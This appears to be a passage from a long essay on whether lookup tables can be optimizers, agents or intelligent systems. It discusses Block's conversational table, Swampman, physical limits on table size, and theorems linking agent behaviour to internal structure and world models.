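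A reader of the post announcing *Discovering Agents* objected that most people think of agents as physical things and would find it odd to call a system plus the process that created it an agent. The reader also thought the line between variables and mechanisms was unclear, because people can change their whole policy in response to a single event.

The unclear line is the more serious problem, because it affects what the test implies about table agents. A table could be keyed on everything a real mouse has experienced over thousands of trials, with each row storing what that mouse would do next. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left, a mouse controlled by the table will go right for a while and then left, as the real mouse would. The table's behaviour after learning has changed in response to the new mechanism, so it passes the test.

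The table itself does not change during the experiment, but the real mouse's way of learning need not change either. If the whole table counts as a policy, that way of learning should count as one too. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on which variables the modeller includes. So their test rules out the 24 arrows, but a modeller who applies it the way Kenton and colleagues apply it to the mouse would have to count a large enough table agent as an agent.

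### Five cases compared

The structural, historical and causal-origin accounts give different information about the same systems. For grid tables and bacteria, they come out as follows.

| System | Does it search when it acts? (structural) | What made it good? (historical) | Would other consequences have made it different? (causal-origin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table computed by the sweep | No | The sweep | Yes, if the change came before the sweep |
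| Copy of that table | No | The same sweep | Yes, but only through consequences on the original grid |
| Table picked from a heap of all tables | No | Whoever picked it | Yes, if the picker wanted a table that worked |
| Table produced by chance | No | Luck | No |
| Evolved bacterium | No | Natural selection | Yes, over many generations |

The structural answer is the same for every table because all of them retrieve arrows in the same way. A bacterium such as *E. coli* does a little more than a table, because it senses changes in food concentration as it swims and turns more often when the concentration falls. This is control in Demski's sense, not selection, so it still involves no search.

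The two accounts of origin also differ about copied tables. Suppose a company takes the 24 arrows from one warehouse and installs them in another without checking its layout, and they happen to work there too. The table's history still includes a search for short routes, but nothing about the second warehouse influenced the arrows, so their success there is as accidental as the rock's success in the pipe. The historical account as it stands misses this because it requires only that there was an optimizer in the past, while on the causal-origin account it also matters what that optimizer was responding to.

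For the table from the heap, the answer similarly depends on how the picker chose it. Testing tables until one worked would count as a search, but a table picked at random is no different from one produced by chance.

### Accidental tables and Swampman

Block judges intelligence by the causes of behaviour inside the machine, though he can sound as if he holds the historical account. He calls his machine's replies echoes of the programmers' intelligence, and writes that only a "partly etiological" idea of intelligent behaviour, meaning one that refers to causes, can separate a machine's own intelligence from its programmers'. Because the causes he means are internal, he considers an accidentally produced machine just as unintelligent, even though it would have no programmers to echo. He also imagines a tape that keeps growing by itself, with no programmers, so that the machine could converse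 for ever, and still denies that this would be enough for intelligence.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar verdict about consciousness. He thinks a table that wrote philosophy papers would not be conscious if someone drew it from the heap by pure chance. He argues that consciousness must involve more than inputs and outputs, because otherwise even a lookup table would be conscious. This assumes what it is meant to show, and one reader replied that a conscious table was no problem at all. Follow-The-Improbability cannot settle the matter, because a lucky draw has no source to trace. So both writers rely on the idea that something is missing inside the table. If so, a computed table lacks it too, and the table's origin makes no difference.

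Donald Davidson's Swampman thought experiment tests the historical account with the opposite case, a being with the right processing but no history. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy goes home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman could not recognize the friends, because he had never met them, and that he had no thoughts and meant nothing by his words. Davidson added that an accidental creature could come to think, but only after it had time to build up a history of interacting with the world.

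Ruth Millikan, in *On Swampkinds*, also denies that Swampman thinks, mainly because he has no evolutionary history. On her view, an organ has a proper function only because of such a history, so nothing makes thinking the function of Swampman's brain. Without a function, his brain cannot work correctly or incorrectly, so he thinks neither truly nor falsely, and she concludes that he does not think at all. Her view belongs to a family of theories, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, on which what a thought is about depends at least partly on functions.

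Millikan considers whether this is only a dispute about words. She replies that psychologists can generalize from some people to others because people belong to one species, whose members resemble each other for reasons such as copied genes and shared selection pressures. People can infer a great deal about Swampman from Davidson, since Swampman is a copy of him. But Swampman has no such link to humanity in general, so she thinks no single empirical science could cover both.

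Millikan's argument does show that a table's history can make one of its entries a mistake. An arrow that points the wrong way in the computed grid table is a mistake, because the sweep was meant to find short routes. The same arrow in a table produced by chance is not a mistake, because nothing in that table's past gave it a purpose. Millikan allows that an observer's interests can also supply a standard, so the arrow would be wrong for someone who decided to use the table to reach the goal.

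But this is weaker support for the view that history decides what is an optimizer. Suppose the lightning had produced the grid's search program instead of a philosopher. The program would find a shortest path, and would find another if someone put a wall in the way and updated its map. It would be very strange to say that the program wasn't optimizing just because no programmer had written it. It is an optimizer under the structural account, and it would also pass the test by Kenton and colleagues, since it would choose different moves if it had a new map of where they led.

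Swampman seems similar as far as intelligence goes. He could solve problems that Davidson had never seen, by reasoning as Davidson would. Davidson and Millikan argue that his thoughts would not be about anything, but someone who accepts this still has to explain how he gets the answers right. It is easier to say that he is intelligent and that his history affects, at most, what his words refer to.

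### The bottle cap's designer

The historical account also seems to count too many things as optimizers. If a table is an optimizer because a search produced it, a bottle cap should be one too, since its designer also searched.

A defender can reply that the account is meant to locate the optimizer and need not call the product an optimizer. Yudkowsky traces the philosophy papers to a conscious source without concluding that the table is conscious. Garrabrant's conjecture allows the architecture to lie entirely outside the program, and Kenton and colleagues say that the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Likewise, a defender can say that the designer optimized the cap and the sweep optimized the arrows without calling the cap or the arrows optimizers.

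The reply works, but it leaves the historical account with little bearing on the table itself. On this reading, the finished table is not an optimizer because it does not do what the sweep did, which is also the reason under the structural account. The history adds an explanation of why the table is good.

The causal-origin account adds more because it can show what a system was optimized for. For example, it can explain why Filan's liver is not optimizing his bank balance. Kenton and colleagues argue that a system is trying to influence something, rather than influencing it incidentally, only if the system would adapt to changes. If livers had not helped his ancestors survive and have children, natural selection would have produced different livers. If his employer stopped paying him, his liver would stay the same. So the liver and the process that created it are directed at survival and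 reproduction, and the money is a side effect.

Yudkowsky applied the idea of tracing improbability to AI. He had met many people who expected an arbitrarily generated powerful AI to behave morally. He argued that any explanation of why a system behaves improbably well has to include how someone chose its design from the huge number of possible ones. Anyone who proposes a table that always gives good answers has to explain the same thing about the table.

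## Whether a large enough table could exist

Even someone who knew the right entry for every row would need enough space to store the table. This is no obstacle for narrow tasks, since the grid table takes 48 bits and the seven-piece chess tables take 18.4 terabytes. A table for conversation has to be far larger, because each new remark multiplies the number of possible conversations.

### Counting conversations

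Block estimated the size of his own machine's tape. The psychologist George Miller had calculated that English has about $10^{30}$ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block assumed, arbitrarily by his own account, that $10^{15}$ of them make sense and that an hour's test would contain about 100 sentences. That gives

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe.

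Block's tree-searcher needs much less, since it stores only one reply to each remark. If the judge types every other sentence, only 50 of the 100 can vary freely, and the tree has about $10^{750}$ final replies. He also suggests holding the test in Basic English, a simplified form of the language with 850 words. Twenty remarks of ten words each then allow $850^{200}$ sequences of words, or about $7.65 \times 10^{585}$. Most of these are nonsense, but they still count because a judge is free to type nonsense.

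In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) calculates that a judge limited to 500 characters could type about $7 \times 10^{988}$ different inputs in a single turn. Restricting the judge to the 10,000 most common words, with a small allowance for invented words and punctuation, leaves about $3 \times 10^{367}$ inputs. The observable universe contains only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ Planck volumes, which are cubes roughly $10^{-35}$ metres across, and physicists expect that nothing smaller could store information. So the replies to the judge's opening remark would not fit in the universe, even with one reply in every Planck volume. Fifty exchanges would need about $(10^{367})^{50}$, or $10^{18,350}$, replies.

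The table must also store how long to wait before each reply. Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both at the same speed would be recognizable as a machine. McDermott leaves out the timing of the judge's typing because it would make the table even larger. If the judge could type one line slowly, type it again quickly and ask which was which, the table would need separate rows for every typing rhythm.

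### Half a minute of talk

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber started with the most storage that physics might allow and calculated how long a test that storage could cover.

He allowed one bit in every Planck volume, or about $10^{105}$ bits per cubic metre. The region of the universe that could affect a machine on Earth is smaller than about $10^{79}$ cubic metres, so the store holds at most about $10^{184}$ bits, which Shieber raised to $10^{200}$ to be safe. Ordinary English carries about one bit of information per character, or five per word, so there are about $2^{5n}$ likely passages of $n$ words. (Miller's estimate agrees, since it gives $10^{30}$ sentences of twenty words and $2^{100}$ is about $10^{30}$.) If the table needs at least one bit for each passage that the judge might produce, then

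$$2^{5n} \le 10^{200}, \qquad n \le \frac{200 \log_2 10}{5} \approx 133$$

Shieber rounds this limit up to 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. No table that fits in the universe could store a reply to everything a judge might say in a longer test.

The result hardly depends on how much information the universe can hold, because each extra word makes the table about 32 times larger. If the universe could hold $10^{1200}$ bits, the limit would rise only to about 800 words, or four minutes. The actual limit may well be lower than 140 words. According to the holographic principle, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold. That would reduce the universe's capacity to about $10^{120}$ bits and the limit to about 80 words.

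A table spread across the universe would also take billions of years to consult. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, therefore accounts for the time a signal needs to travel between the judge and the stored reply. Even with a bit in every Planck volume, the longest test such a table could pass lasts about 27 seconds, or 18 if surface area limits how much it can store. A table with a radius of one mile and a terabit in each cubic centimetre could pass a test of 5.6 seconds, or about nineteen words. Shieber concludes that nobody could seriously call such a short exchange a Turing test.

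These figures apply to a table with a reply to everything, but a judge asks only a few questions, and a small table could hold the replies to those. Shieber answers this objection with an idea from computer science called an interactive proof, in which someone becomes confident of a claim by asking random questions. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to at most half of all possible sequences of remarks. The chance that it succeeds on more than three-quarters of $k$ randomly chosen sequences is less than $e^{-k/16}$. This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 sequences and 1 in $10^{27}$ for 1,000. A machine that keeps passing therefore almost certainly has sensible replies to more than half of all sequences, and a table holding that many replies would still be too large to exist.

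This depends on the judge being unpredictable, because someone could store replies to just the most common small talk, much as the partial eight-piece chess tables favour common positions. Shieber describes a rigged demonstration in which the questioner keeps to topics the program handles well. The transcript impresses outsiders but is not evidence of general ability.

### Adding from a book

Tables grow just as quickly for simple arithmetic. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque uses this fact against John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which someone who knows no Chinese replies to Chinese messages by following instructions in a book. Searle claimed that the person could memorize the whole book and still not understand Chinese, but Levesque says that whether this is true depends on the book.

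Levesque imagines a person who cannot add and who receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, and so on for twenty levels. The person uses the first number to choose a chapter, the second to choose a section, and so on until the twentieth leads to the sum. Book A has $(10^{10})^{20} = 10^{200}$ entries. If the universe contained $10^{100}$ atoms, as he assumes, each atom would have to store $10^{100}$ sums. A shortened edition with $10^{20}$ entries, about the most he thought anyone could store, would contain the answer for only one in every $10^{180}$ possible lists.

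Book B is a pamphlet with a 100-entry table of the sums of any two digits, and instructions for carrying and for working through the columns from right to left. Levesque says that someone who memorized Book A would only be looking up sums, but someone who memorized Book B would be adding, even if nobody had told them that the marks were numbers.

Levesque thinks Book A gives Searle no support, because it cannot exist. He admits that this alone doesn't show that everyone who produces the right sums is adding, since some other trick might fit in a book of reasonable size.

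The two books' demands also grow at different rates. If the lists had twenty-one numbers, Book A would need ten billion times as many entries, while Book B would need only a slight change to its instructions and about a twentieth more work. Computational complexity theory studies this kind of growth. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), Scott Aaronson argues that the theory can clarify several philosophical problems, though he does not claim that it dissolves them. Both books would work with unlimited time and memory, but they differ in how quickly their demands grow, and this difference would remain in a universe of any size.

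### What logical possibility can prove

Block's machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition, but he also argues that it could physically exist. He suggests that matter somewhere may be infinitely divisible, so that the tapes could fit inside a human head and creatures the size of electrons could do the recording. Shieber replies that the surface-area limit on information applies however finely matter can be divided.

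Block then considers a behaviourist who offers the neo-Turing Test conception as a law of psychology instead of a definition. Block replies that physics determines how much information fits in a given space. In a universe with different physics, people could have the same psychology as they do here and live alongside his machine. If so, the machine would still be a counterexample, and no law of human psychology could equate intelligence with sensible replies.

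The logical possibility of such a table clearly counts against defining intelligence as passing a Turing test. Shieber agrees that the machine is conceptually possible and that passing therefore cannot logically guarantee intelligence. But logical possibility does not count against the claim that passing is excellent evidence of intelligence in the actual universe. According to Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, Turing never claimed more than that. Anyone who wants to use the table against this weaker claim has to show that it could physically exist, and Shieber's figures are strong evidence that it couldn't. As Shieber points out, this doesn't establish that a machine that passes is intelligent, because the figures rule out only memorization. They don't rule out Block's particle simulator, for example, because it stores no conversations.

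Size matters less to the dispute over whether a table can be an optimizer, because that dispute applies to tables people have already built, such as those that play some chess endgames perfectly.

Block points out that people's conversations are limited too, because people die. A critic might reply that a person with unlimited memory and no distractions could go on for ever. Block grants that this may be true, but to say so the critic has to separate a person's memory from the mechanisms that process language, and a behaviourist cannot appeal to such internal parts. Real memories are also finite. If people can remember at most two hundred years of conversation, the programmers could perhaps write a thousand years of it and join the end to the beginning. The machine could then talk indefinitely without seeming to repeat itself.

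### Postponing the explosion

Block also found an ambiguity in Dennett's condition that an intelligent system must avert an exponential explosion of search. "Averting" could mean postponing the explosion for long enough or avoiding it altogether. If postponing is enough, Block's machine or some variant of it might count as intelligent, because it might get through a reasonable test before running out of room. If the system must avoid the explosion altogether, people might not count, since human thought may also rely on methods that become unmanageable when problems are long enough.

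Shieber's later calculations largely remove the first difficulty. A pure table runs out of room within half a minute, so a definition that requires a system to last an hour excludes the table and still includes people. Shieber also restates the condition in terms of storage, because the table's size grows exponentially, while the time needed to follow one branch of the tree does not. This is still a condition on what happens inside the machine, as Block had objected, but Shieber argues that a judge can check it from outside by making the test long enough.

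Block hopes that memory-saving tricks, such as having Aunt Bertha ramble without listening, could make a variant of his machine possible, but he admits that they would only delay the combinatorial explosion. McDermott objects that a trick that saved enough memory would turn the table into some other kind of program. For example, if the judge says, "My name is Pradeep. Remember that," a complete table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might have given. A programmer could instead store the name in one place and insert it wherever a reply needed it, so that one branch would work for all names. The program would then be storing a fact about the judge, which is a small step towards an ordinary conversational program.

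### Turning a program into a table

Block ignores practical limits, so his critic McDermott can too. McDermott assumes that some ordinary program models Aunt Bertha well enough to converse for an hour. It reads a remark, works out a reply, updates its stored beliefs and waits for the next remark. A compiler, a program that rewrites other programs, could give it a separate branch for each of the $10^{367}$ possible opening remarks. The remark is then known in each branch, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and write it in. Once the compiler has done this for every exchange that fits into an hour, the program is just an enormous list of conditions and replies, which makes it a lookup table.

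No step changes the replies the program would give. McDermott sees no step at which it could have lost its intelligence, so he concludes that nobody can simply dismiss the idea that the table is intelligent. He also prefers this origin for the table to Block's, in which a team of writers fills it in, because he thinks that table would only relay the writers' thoughts, however long the delay.

However, a change can be real even if no single step seems to make it. An engineer can turn the grid's search circuit into 24 arrows one layer at a time, and at the end it no longer compares any moves. Similarly, McDermott explains that the original Aunt Bertha program might record once that her husband is called Herb and use that record whenever the subject came up. The finished table has no such record, and the name appears separately in a huge number of replies. The compiler found those replies by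 carrying out the original program's reasoning in advance, so if that reasoning was thought, the thinking happened during compilation. The argument shows that a conversational table would not need human authors, but it is a much less convincing reason to call the table intelligent.

### The shortest possible table

Size can also help show whether a particular program is a table. In *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), Harwood imagines a box that contains a program of known length and gives the right output for every input anyone has tried. A program that calculates its answers stays the same length however many inputs people test, but a table has to contain every tested input and its output. After enough tests, a table would no longer fit within the known length.

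To find that point, Harwood works out the shortest table that could hold $N$ tested inputs and their $N$ outputs, which makes $2N$ entries. The table may replace each string with a short code. Let $a_i$ be the number of times string $i$ appears in the table and $\ell_i$ the length of its code in bits, so that the total length is

$$L = \sum_i a_i \ell_i$$

The codes cannot all be short, because there are only two codes of one bit, four of two bits, and so on. If the program is to tell where each code ends without extra markers, the lengths must satisfy a rule known as the Kraft–McMillan inequality:

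$$\sum_i 2^{-\ell_i} \le 1$$

The total is smallest when this sum equals 1 and each $2^{-\ell_i}$ is proportional to $a_i$. Since the $a_i$ add up to $2N$, this means that $2^{-\ell_i} = a_i/2N$, and therefore

$$\ell_i = \log_2 \frac{2N}{a_i}, \qquad L_{\min} = \sum_i a_i \log_2 \frac{2N}{a_i} = 2N \cdot H$$

$H$ is the entropy of the entries, which here is the average number of bits each one needs. Common strings get shorter codes than rare ones. If all the inputs and outputs are different, each $a_i$ is 1 and the minimum is $2N \log_2(2N)$ bits.

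For example, suppose the box seems to append a thousand zeros to every string it receives, and its program is 10,000 bits long. A table of 500 different inputs and their outputs needs at least $1{,}000 \times \log_2 1{,}000$, or about 9,966 bits, which would just fit. A table of 502 inputs needs about 10,011 bits, so after 502 correct answers, the program cannot be a table of this kind. If the box answered only yes or no, each about half the time, ruling out such a table would take 792 correct answers, because repeated outputs have short codes. Harwood therefore recommends testing inputs that should produce many different outputs.

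Real tables need more space than the minimum, since the program must decode and search the entries. The test also doesn't show that the box calculates the function the tester has in mind, because it might calculate another function that agrees with it on every input tried so far.

The bound applies only to tables that store their inputs, and many tables don't. The codes for the 424 trillion positions in the seven-piece chess tables would alone take about 2,600 terabytes, but the actual files take 18.4. The program uses the position to calculate where to look, so the files don't need to store the positions. By Harwood's definition the files are not a lookup table, although most people would call them one. A reader of the post noted that a program might also scramble its input into a row number, and suggested counting different outputs instead. A 10,000-bit program that stored only outputs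 could hold about 1,000 different ones, so the tester would need roughly twice as many correct answers.

### Where compression becomes calculation

Another reader of *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* doubted that the distinction mattered, since a program that calculates a function is in effect a very good compression of the function's table. Some programs also combine calculation and lookup. For example, a program might calculate the last digit of a whole number and then look up that digit's square in a ten-row table.

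Harwood answers that a table, however compactly it is encoded, still has an identifiable row for each input and its output. In the last-digit program, a single row serves 7, 17, 27 and every other number that ends in 7. Taking the last digit discards the rest of the number, so it isn't just a shorter way of writing the input. The program as a whole captures something about the function, even though part of it is a table. The same is true of Levesque's Book B, where 100 sums of digits are enough for every column of every list.

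This separates the clear cases, but a program can share its rows among more or fewer inputs, so many real programs fall in between. Harwood accepts this and agrees that the distinction hardly matters if two programs give the same output for every possible input. The distinction matters when there are more possible inputs than a table could hold, because the table must fail on some of them, while a program that calculates the function need not. Some theorems about agents limit the length of programs for a similar reason, and the number of weights in a neural network limits how much it can memorize.

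### Short programs and fast programs

A penalty on length counts against tables, but a penalty on running time can favour them. The software that generated the seven-piece chess tables is tiny compared with the files it produced. Someone with only the software could still find any result, but it would take months of computing instead of a fraction of a second.

Suppose a program's cost is its length in bits plus $c$ times the number of steps it takes to answer. With invented figures, a program that calculates its answers might be 10,000 bits long and take 1,000 steps, while a table for the same task is a million bits long and takes 10 steps. The table is cheaper when

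$$c > \frac{1{,}000{,}000 - 10{,}000}{1{,}000 - 10} = 1{,}000$$

that is, when saving one step is worth more than 1,000 bits of storage. The form of the penalty matters as well. If the cost were the length plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, the table's greater speed would be worth less than 7 bits, and the shorter program would win easily.

A table is not always faster than a shorter program. The rule "go right if you can, otherwise go up" is shorter than the grid table and about as fast. For adding twenty ten-digit numbers, Levesque's pamphlet requires 600 lookups in its table of digit sums, while the reader of Book A makes 20 choices of chapter, section and so on. Book A saves 580 steps but needs $10^{200}$ entries, and its 20 steps would be slow. Even with one entry in every Planck volume, the book would be so large that light would take about three quadrillion years to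 travel from its edge to its centre.

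## Whether new goals and new situations expose a table

On the five-by-five grid, the table of 24 arrows fails when the goal moves from the top right corner to the bottom left. Every arrow points right or up, so the walker still heads for the top right corner. Fixing the table would require replacing 23 arrows and adding one for the cell where the goal used to be. The search program needs only the goal's new location, which takes five bits, to find a shortest path there.

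Retargeting means giving a system a new goal and having it pursue that goal competently without anyone rebuilding it. This test doesn't reliably distinguish a table from a searcher, because a table can pass if its builder plans for new goals. If the key includes the goal's cell as well as the walker's, a table with 25 × 24 = 600 entries covers every goal on the grid. Failing the test doesn't show that a program is a table either, since the rule "go right if you can, otherwise go up" also fails.

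Passing such a test also doesn't show that a program searches. On an open grid, a good move depends only on whether the goal is to the left, to the right or in the same column, and whether it is above, below or in the same row. That makes nine combinations, including one where the walker has already arrived. So a program can compare the walker's location with the goal's, look up the result in an eight-row table, and reach any goal on an open grid of any size without comparing possible moves.

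### Moving the walls

Walls spoil this shortcut, because the best first step may lead away from the goal. There are 40 internal edges between neighbouring cells, and each may or may not have a wall, so there are $2^{40}$ layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. A table keyed on the walker, the goal and the walls needs

$$600 \times 2^{40} \approx 6.6 \times 10^{14}$$

entries. (Some layouts cut the walker off from the goal, and then any entry will do.) At two bits per move, that is about 165 terabytes, nine times the size of the seven-piece chess tables. It would be a foolish thing to build, but someone could build it, and the walker would then handle every goal and every layout perfectly.

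On a grid with $k$ cells on each side, the table has $k^2(k^2-1) \times 2^{2k(k-1)}$ entries. The search program stays the same length as the grid grows, though it needs more memory for the map and its working data.

| Cells per side | Internal edges | Entries in the table | Most cells one search visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 6.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 25 |
| 6 | 60 | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 36 |
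| 10 | 180 | 1.5 × 10<sup>58</sup> | 100 |

For any finite set of tests, some table can therefore pass them all, even if they include new goals and new obstacles. "New" only means that the builder didn't foresee them. The two programs differ in how fast their resource needs grow as the tests become more varied. Researchers who want to prove that good behaviour requires a certain structure have to account for this growth in their theorems.

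### Two filters for policies

According to Dovetail's *Agent structure problem*, Garrabrant's conjecture about agent-like behaviour and agent-like architecture became better known when John Wentworth described his own version and offered a bounty for progress on it. Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* sets out what a theorem might look like.

Altair imagines running every policy in each of a large class of environments for some length of time, then giving each policy a single score for overall performance. The first filter discards low-scoring policies, but the table versions of good policies survive it.

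The other filter discards policies with long descriptions, which soon excludes table agents because they need so many rows. A shorter program that produces the same behaviour may pass the filter, and it must be shorter because it uses some regularity in the table. On the grid with walls, a limit of a million bits would exclude the full table but not the search program.

*What environment properties select agents for world modeling* contains an informal version of this argument. A system with limited memory cannot rely on stored answers when the right response can't be interpolated from fairly few examples. Walls create such situations because adding one can reverse the best move in a cell some distance away.

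The limits need some care. If the length limit is too strict, no policy that remains will do well, so Altair keeps it at least as long as the description of an ideal agent. Altair also measures how far each policy falls short of ideal performance, because a fixed target that kept rising would eventually exclude everything. The hoped-for theorem would then say that every surviving policy $\pi$ satisfies

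$$A(\pi) \ge g(t, \varepsilon, \ell)$$

where $A(\pi)$ is the policy's degree of agent structure, $t$ is how long it ran, $\varepsilon$ is the largest permitted shortfall and $\ell$ is the length limit. An ideal agent would have $A = 1$ and a table perhaps $A = 0$. Someone who knew a trained model's size, performance and running time could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

Altair does not call this a conjecture yet, because most of its parts are specified only by the types of their inputs and outputs. The biggest gap is $A$. Nobody has defined how to measure the amount of planning, world-modelling or valuing in an arbitrary program, and the inequality has no content without such a measure. It is also trivially true if $g$ is always zero.

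The class of environments matters just as much, because a length limit rules out tables but not simple tricks. If every environment is a maze without loops, "stay against the left wall" always finds the exit, and Altair agrees that this short rule has nothing interesting to do with agency. If the score counts only whether the walker eventually reaches the goal, even random steps will succeed in any grid where a path exists. A theorem about agents therefore needs environments varied enough that no simple trick works in all of them.

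Dovetail considers a negative answer useful too. It argues that if systems can perform reliably in many environments without being structured like agents, they would be less dangerous, and society might have safe systems worth building. But according to the argument from effects, the absence of agent structure is reassuring only if it changes what the system does.

### Tables in a growing world

Altair also suggests requiring policies to be robust, because any finite table runs out of rows if the class of environments is large enough. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, turns this suggestion into a theorem.

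The theorem uses a sequence of finite environments, each of which contains all the states and goals of the one before. Nothing can move from the older part of an environment into the newer part. For example, environment $n$ could be a building with $n$ separate rooms, where room 1 is a single cell, room 2 is a two-by-two grid, and so on. A trial consists of a starting cell and a goal in the same room. A policy's performance in environment $n$ is the sum of its chances of success over all the trials there:

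$$\text{Perf}_n(\pi) = \sum_{(g,s)} P(\pi \text{ reaches } g \text{ from } s)$$

The post defines a policy's robustness as how fast this sum grows with $n$, instead of how large it is in any one environment.

A table has finitely many rows, so the post adds a default action that the policy takes when no row matches. Each row's key includes the whole history and the goal, so the row belongs to one particular trial. Only a finite set $C$ of trials therefore has any rows.

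In the trials in $C$, the table can succeed at most every time, which adds at most $|C|$ to its performance, where $|C|$ is the number of trials in the set. In all other trials, it never finds a matching row, at the start or later, because the starting cell and the goal remain part of the key throughout. It therefore behaves exactly like a policy that always takes the default action. This gives

$$\text{Perf}_n(\text{table}) \le |C| + \text{Perf}_n(\text{default})$$

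The first term stays fixed as the building grows, so the table's long-run performance grows no faster than its default action's, however good the rows are. If the default keeps failing, the table's performance stops growing.

A room with $k$ cells on each side has $k^2(k^2-1)$ trials with different starting and goal cells. The default "always go right" succeeds only when the goal is further along the same row, which happens in $k^2(k-1)/2$ trials. That is one trial in 22 in a ten-by-ten room and one in 202 in a hundred-by-hundred room. Over the whole building, the default's performance grows roughly as $n^4$. A policy that compares the current location with the goal's succeeds everywhere, so its performance grows roughly as $n^5$, and it therefore cannot be a table with a default.

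If all the rooms were five-by-five, the default would succeed in 50 trials per room and the better policy in all 600. Both totals would grow in proportion to $n$, so comparing growth rates would not distinguish the two. The inequality would still distinguish them, because the gap grows by 550 with each room and eventually exceeds any fixed $|C|$. The proof therefore supports a slightly stronger conclusion than the one in the post.

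### What the loops amount to

So far the theorem shows only that a sufficiently robust policy isn't a table. To work out what it must be instead, the post assumes that every policy runs on a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. The machine reads its input one symbol at a time, changes state after each symbol, and outputs the action attached to the state it ends in.

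If only one action had infinitely many inputs leading to it, the policy would be a table, because someone could list the finitely many exceptions and make that action the default. A more robust policy must therefore have at least two actions, each with infinitely many inputs that lead to it. Some of those inputs have more symbols than the automaton has states, so the automaton must enter some state twice while reading one of them. Repeating the symbols it read between those two visits produces another input that leads to the same action.

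The post's proof shows that loops in the automaton lead to at least two different actions. This is weaker than the post's conclusion that the automaton contains at least two distinct "classifying" cycles, one for each action, because a single loop can serve both. For example, an automaton with one state marked "left" and another marked "right" has only one loop if it switches between them with every symbol. The automaton for a table already has a loop, because its default state returns to itself, so the added structure is a loop that leads to another action.

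This is very little, since the automaton that switches between "left" and "right" has the required structure even though it ignores everything about its input except the length. The theorem also allows almost any code for histories and goals, as long as different inputs get different strings. Someone could choose a code in which the first symbol is always the best action. The automaton would then only need to copy that symbol, because the code's designer would already have worked out the best action for each input.

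The post describes the result as a starting point, far from enough to justify calling a policy an agent. It reports a similar result for pushdown automata, which also have a stack for storing symbols, and leaves more powerful machines for later. Its main contribution is to show that a claim about structure can follow from behaviour. But the behaviour is a growth rate, which nobody can observe in finitely many tests. Harwood's bound on the shortest possible table is more practical because it needs only a finite number of correct answers.

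### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove a more ambitious theorem in *General agents need world models*. If an agent is competent at enough goals, an observer can work out how its environment behaves just by watching its choices. A later version of the paper, with Alexis Bellot as a fourth author, is titled *General agents contain world models*.

Their environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability. They use "world model" to mean a good estimate of these probabilities. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals to achieve in order or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth $n$ if, for every goal of at most that depth, its chance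 of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

Suppose the centre cell of the grid is icy, so that the command "right" moves the walker one cell to the right with an unknown probability $p$. An observer gives the walker a goal with two options:

- go up first, and then have "right" work at most $k$ times in the next 20 attempts from the centre cell;
- go down first, and then have it work more than $k$ times in those 20 attempts.

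The walker's first move commits it to one of them, so a competent walker picks the more likely one. The observer repeats this with every $k$ from 0 to 20. Suppose $p$ is 0.75. When $k$ is 14, the chance of more than 14 successes is about 0.62, so the walker goes down. When $k$ is 15, the chance of at most 15 successes is about 0.59, so it goes up. The observer sees the walker switch at 15 out of 20 and estimates that $p$ is 0.75. An optimal walker would switch at the same point for any $p$ between about 0.72 and 0.77, so a finer estimate requires more attempts.

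Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate $\hat p$ satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Twenty attempts give a depth of 41, because each attempt adds two subgoals and the first move adds one. For an optimal walker with $p = 0.75$, the error is at most about 0.10 at that depth and at most about 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even if the walker has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success, the error at depth 1,001 is at most about 0.06. So we can still learn a great deal from an agent that usually fails, as long as it is competent in this relative sense at very long goals.

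The result does not extend to agents that care only about what happens immediately after their first action. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect performance on such goals determines nothing about the individual probabilities, because the agent needs to know only which action is better, not by how much.

They also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee accurate estimates. The estimates were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents became competent at deeper goals.

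### A table that contains the same model

The observer never looks inside the walker. In the example, the evidence is 21 first moves: "down" for every $k$ from 0 to 14 and "up" for every $k$ from 15 to 20. If someone copies those moves into a table with 21 rows, the observer gets the same estimate from the table.

The table can be a competent agent without choosing well after its first move. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) explains why, although the paper is not about tables. These goals have no time limit, so a walker that moves at random after its first step will eventually make all 20 attempts, and its chance of success is as high as any walker's. It only has to get the comparison at the start right.

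So 21 stored moves, followed by random steps, are optimal for these 21 goals. The same method works for every combination of starting cell, command and other cell where the walker might end up, and takes 25 × 4 × 24 × 21 = 50,400 rows. An observer could recover the probability of each outcome from the table to within about 0.11, although no row contains a probability and the program that reads the rows never predicts anything.

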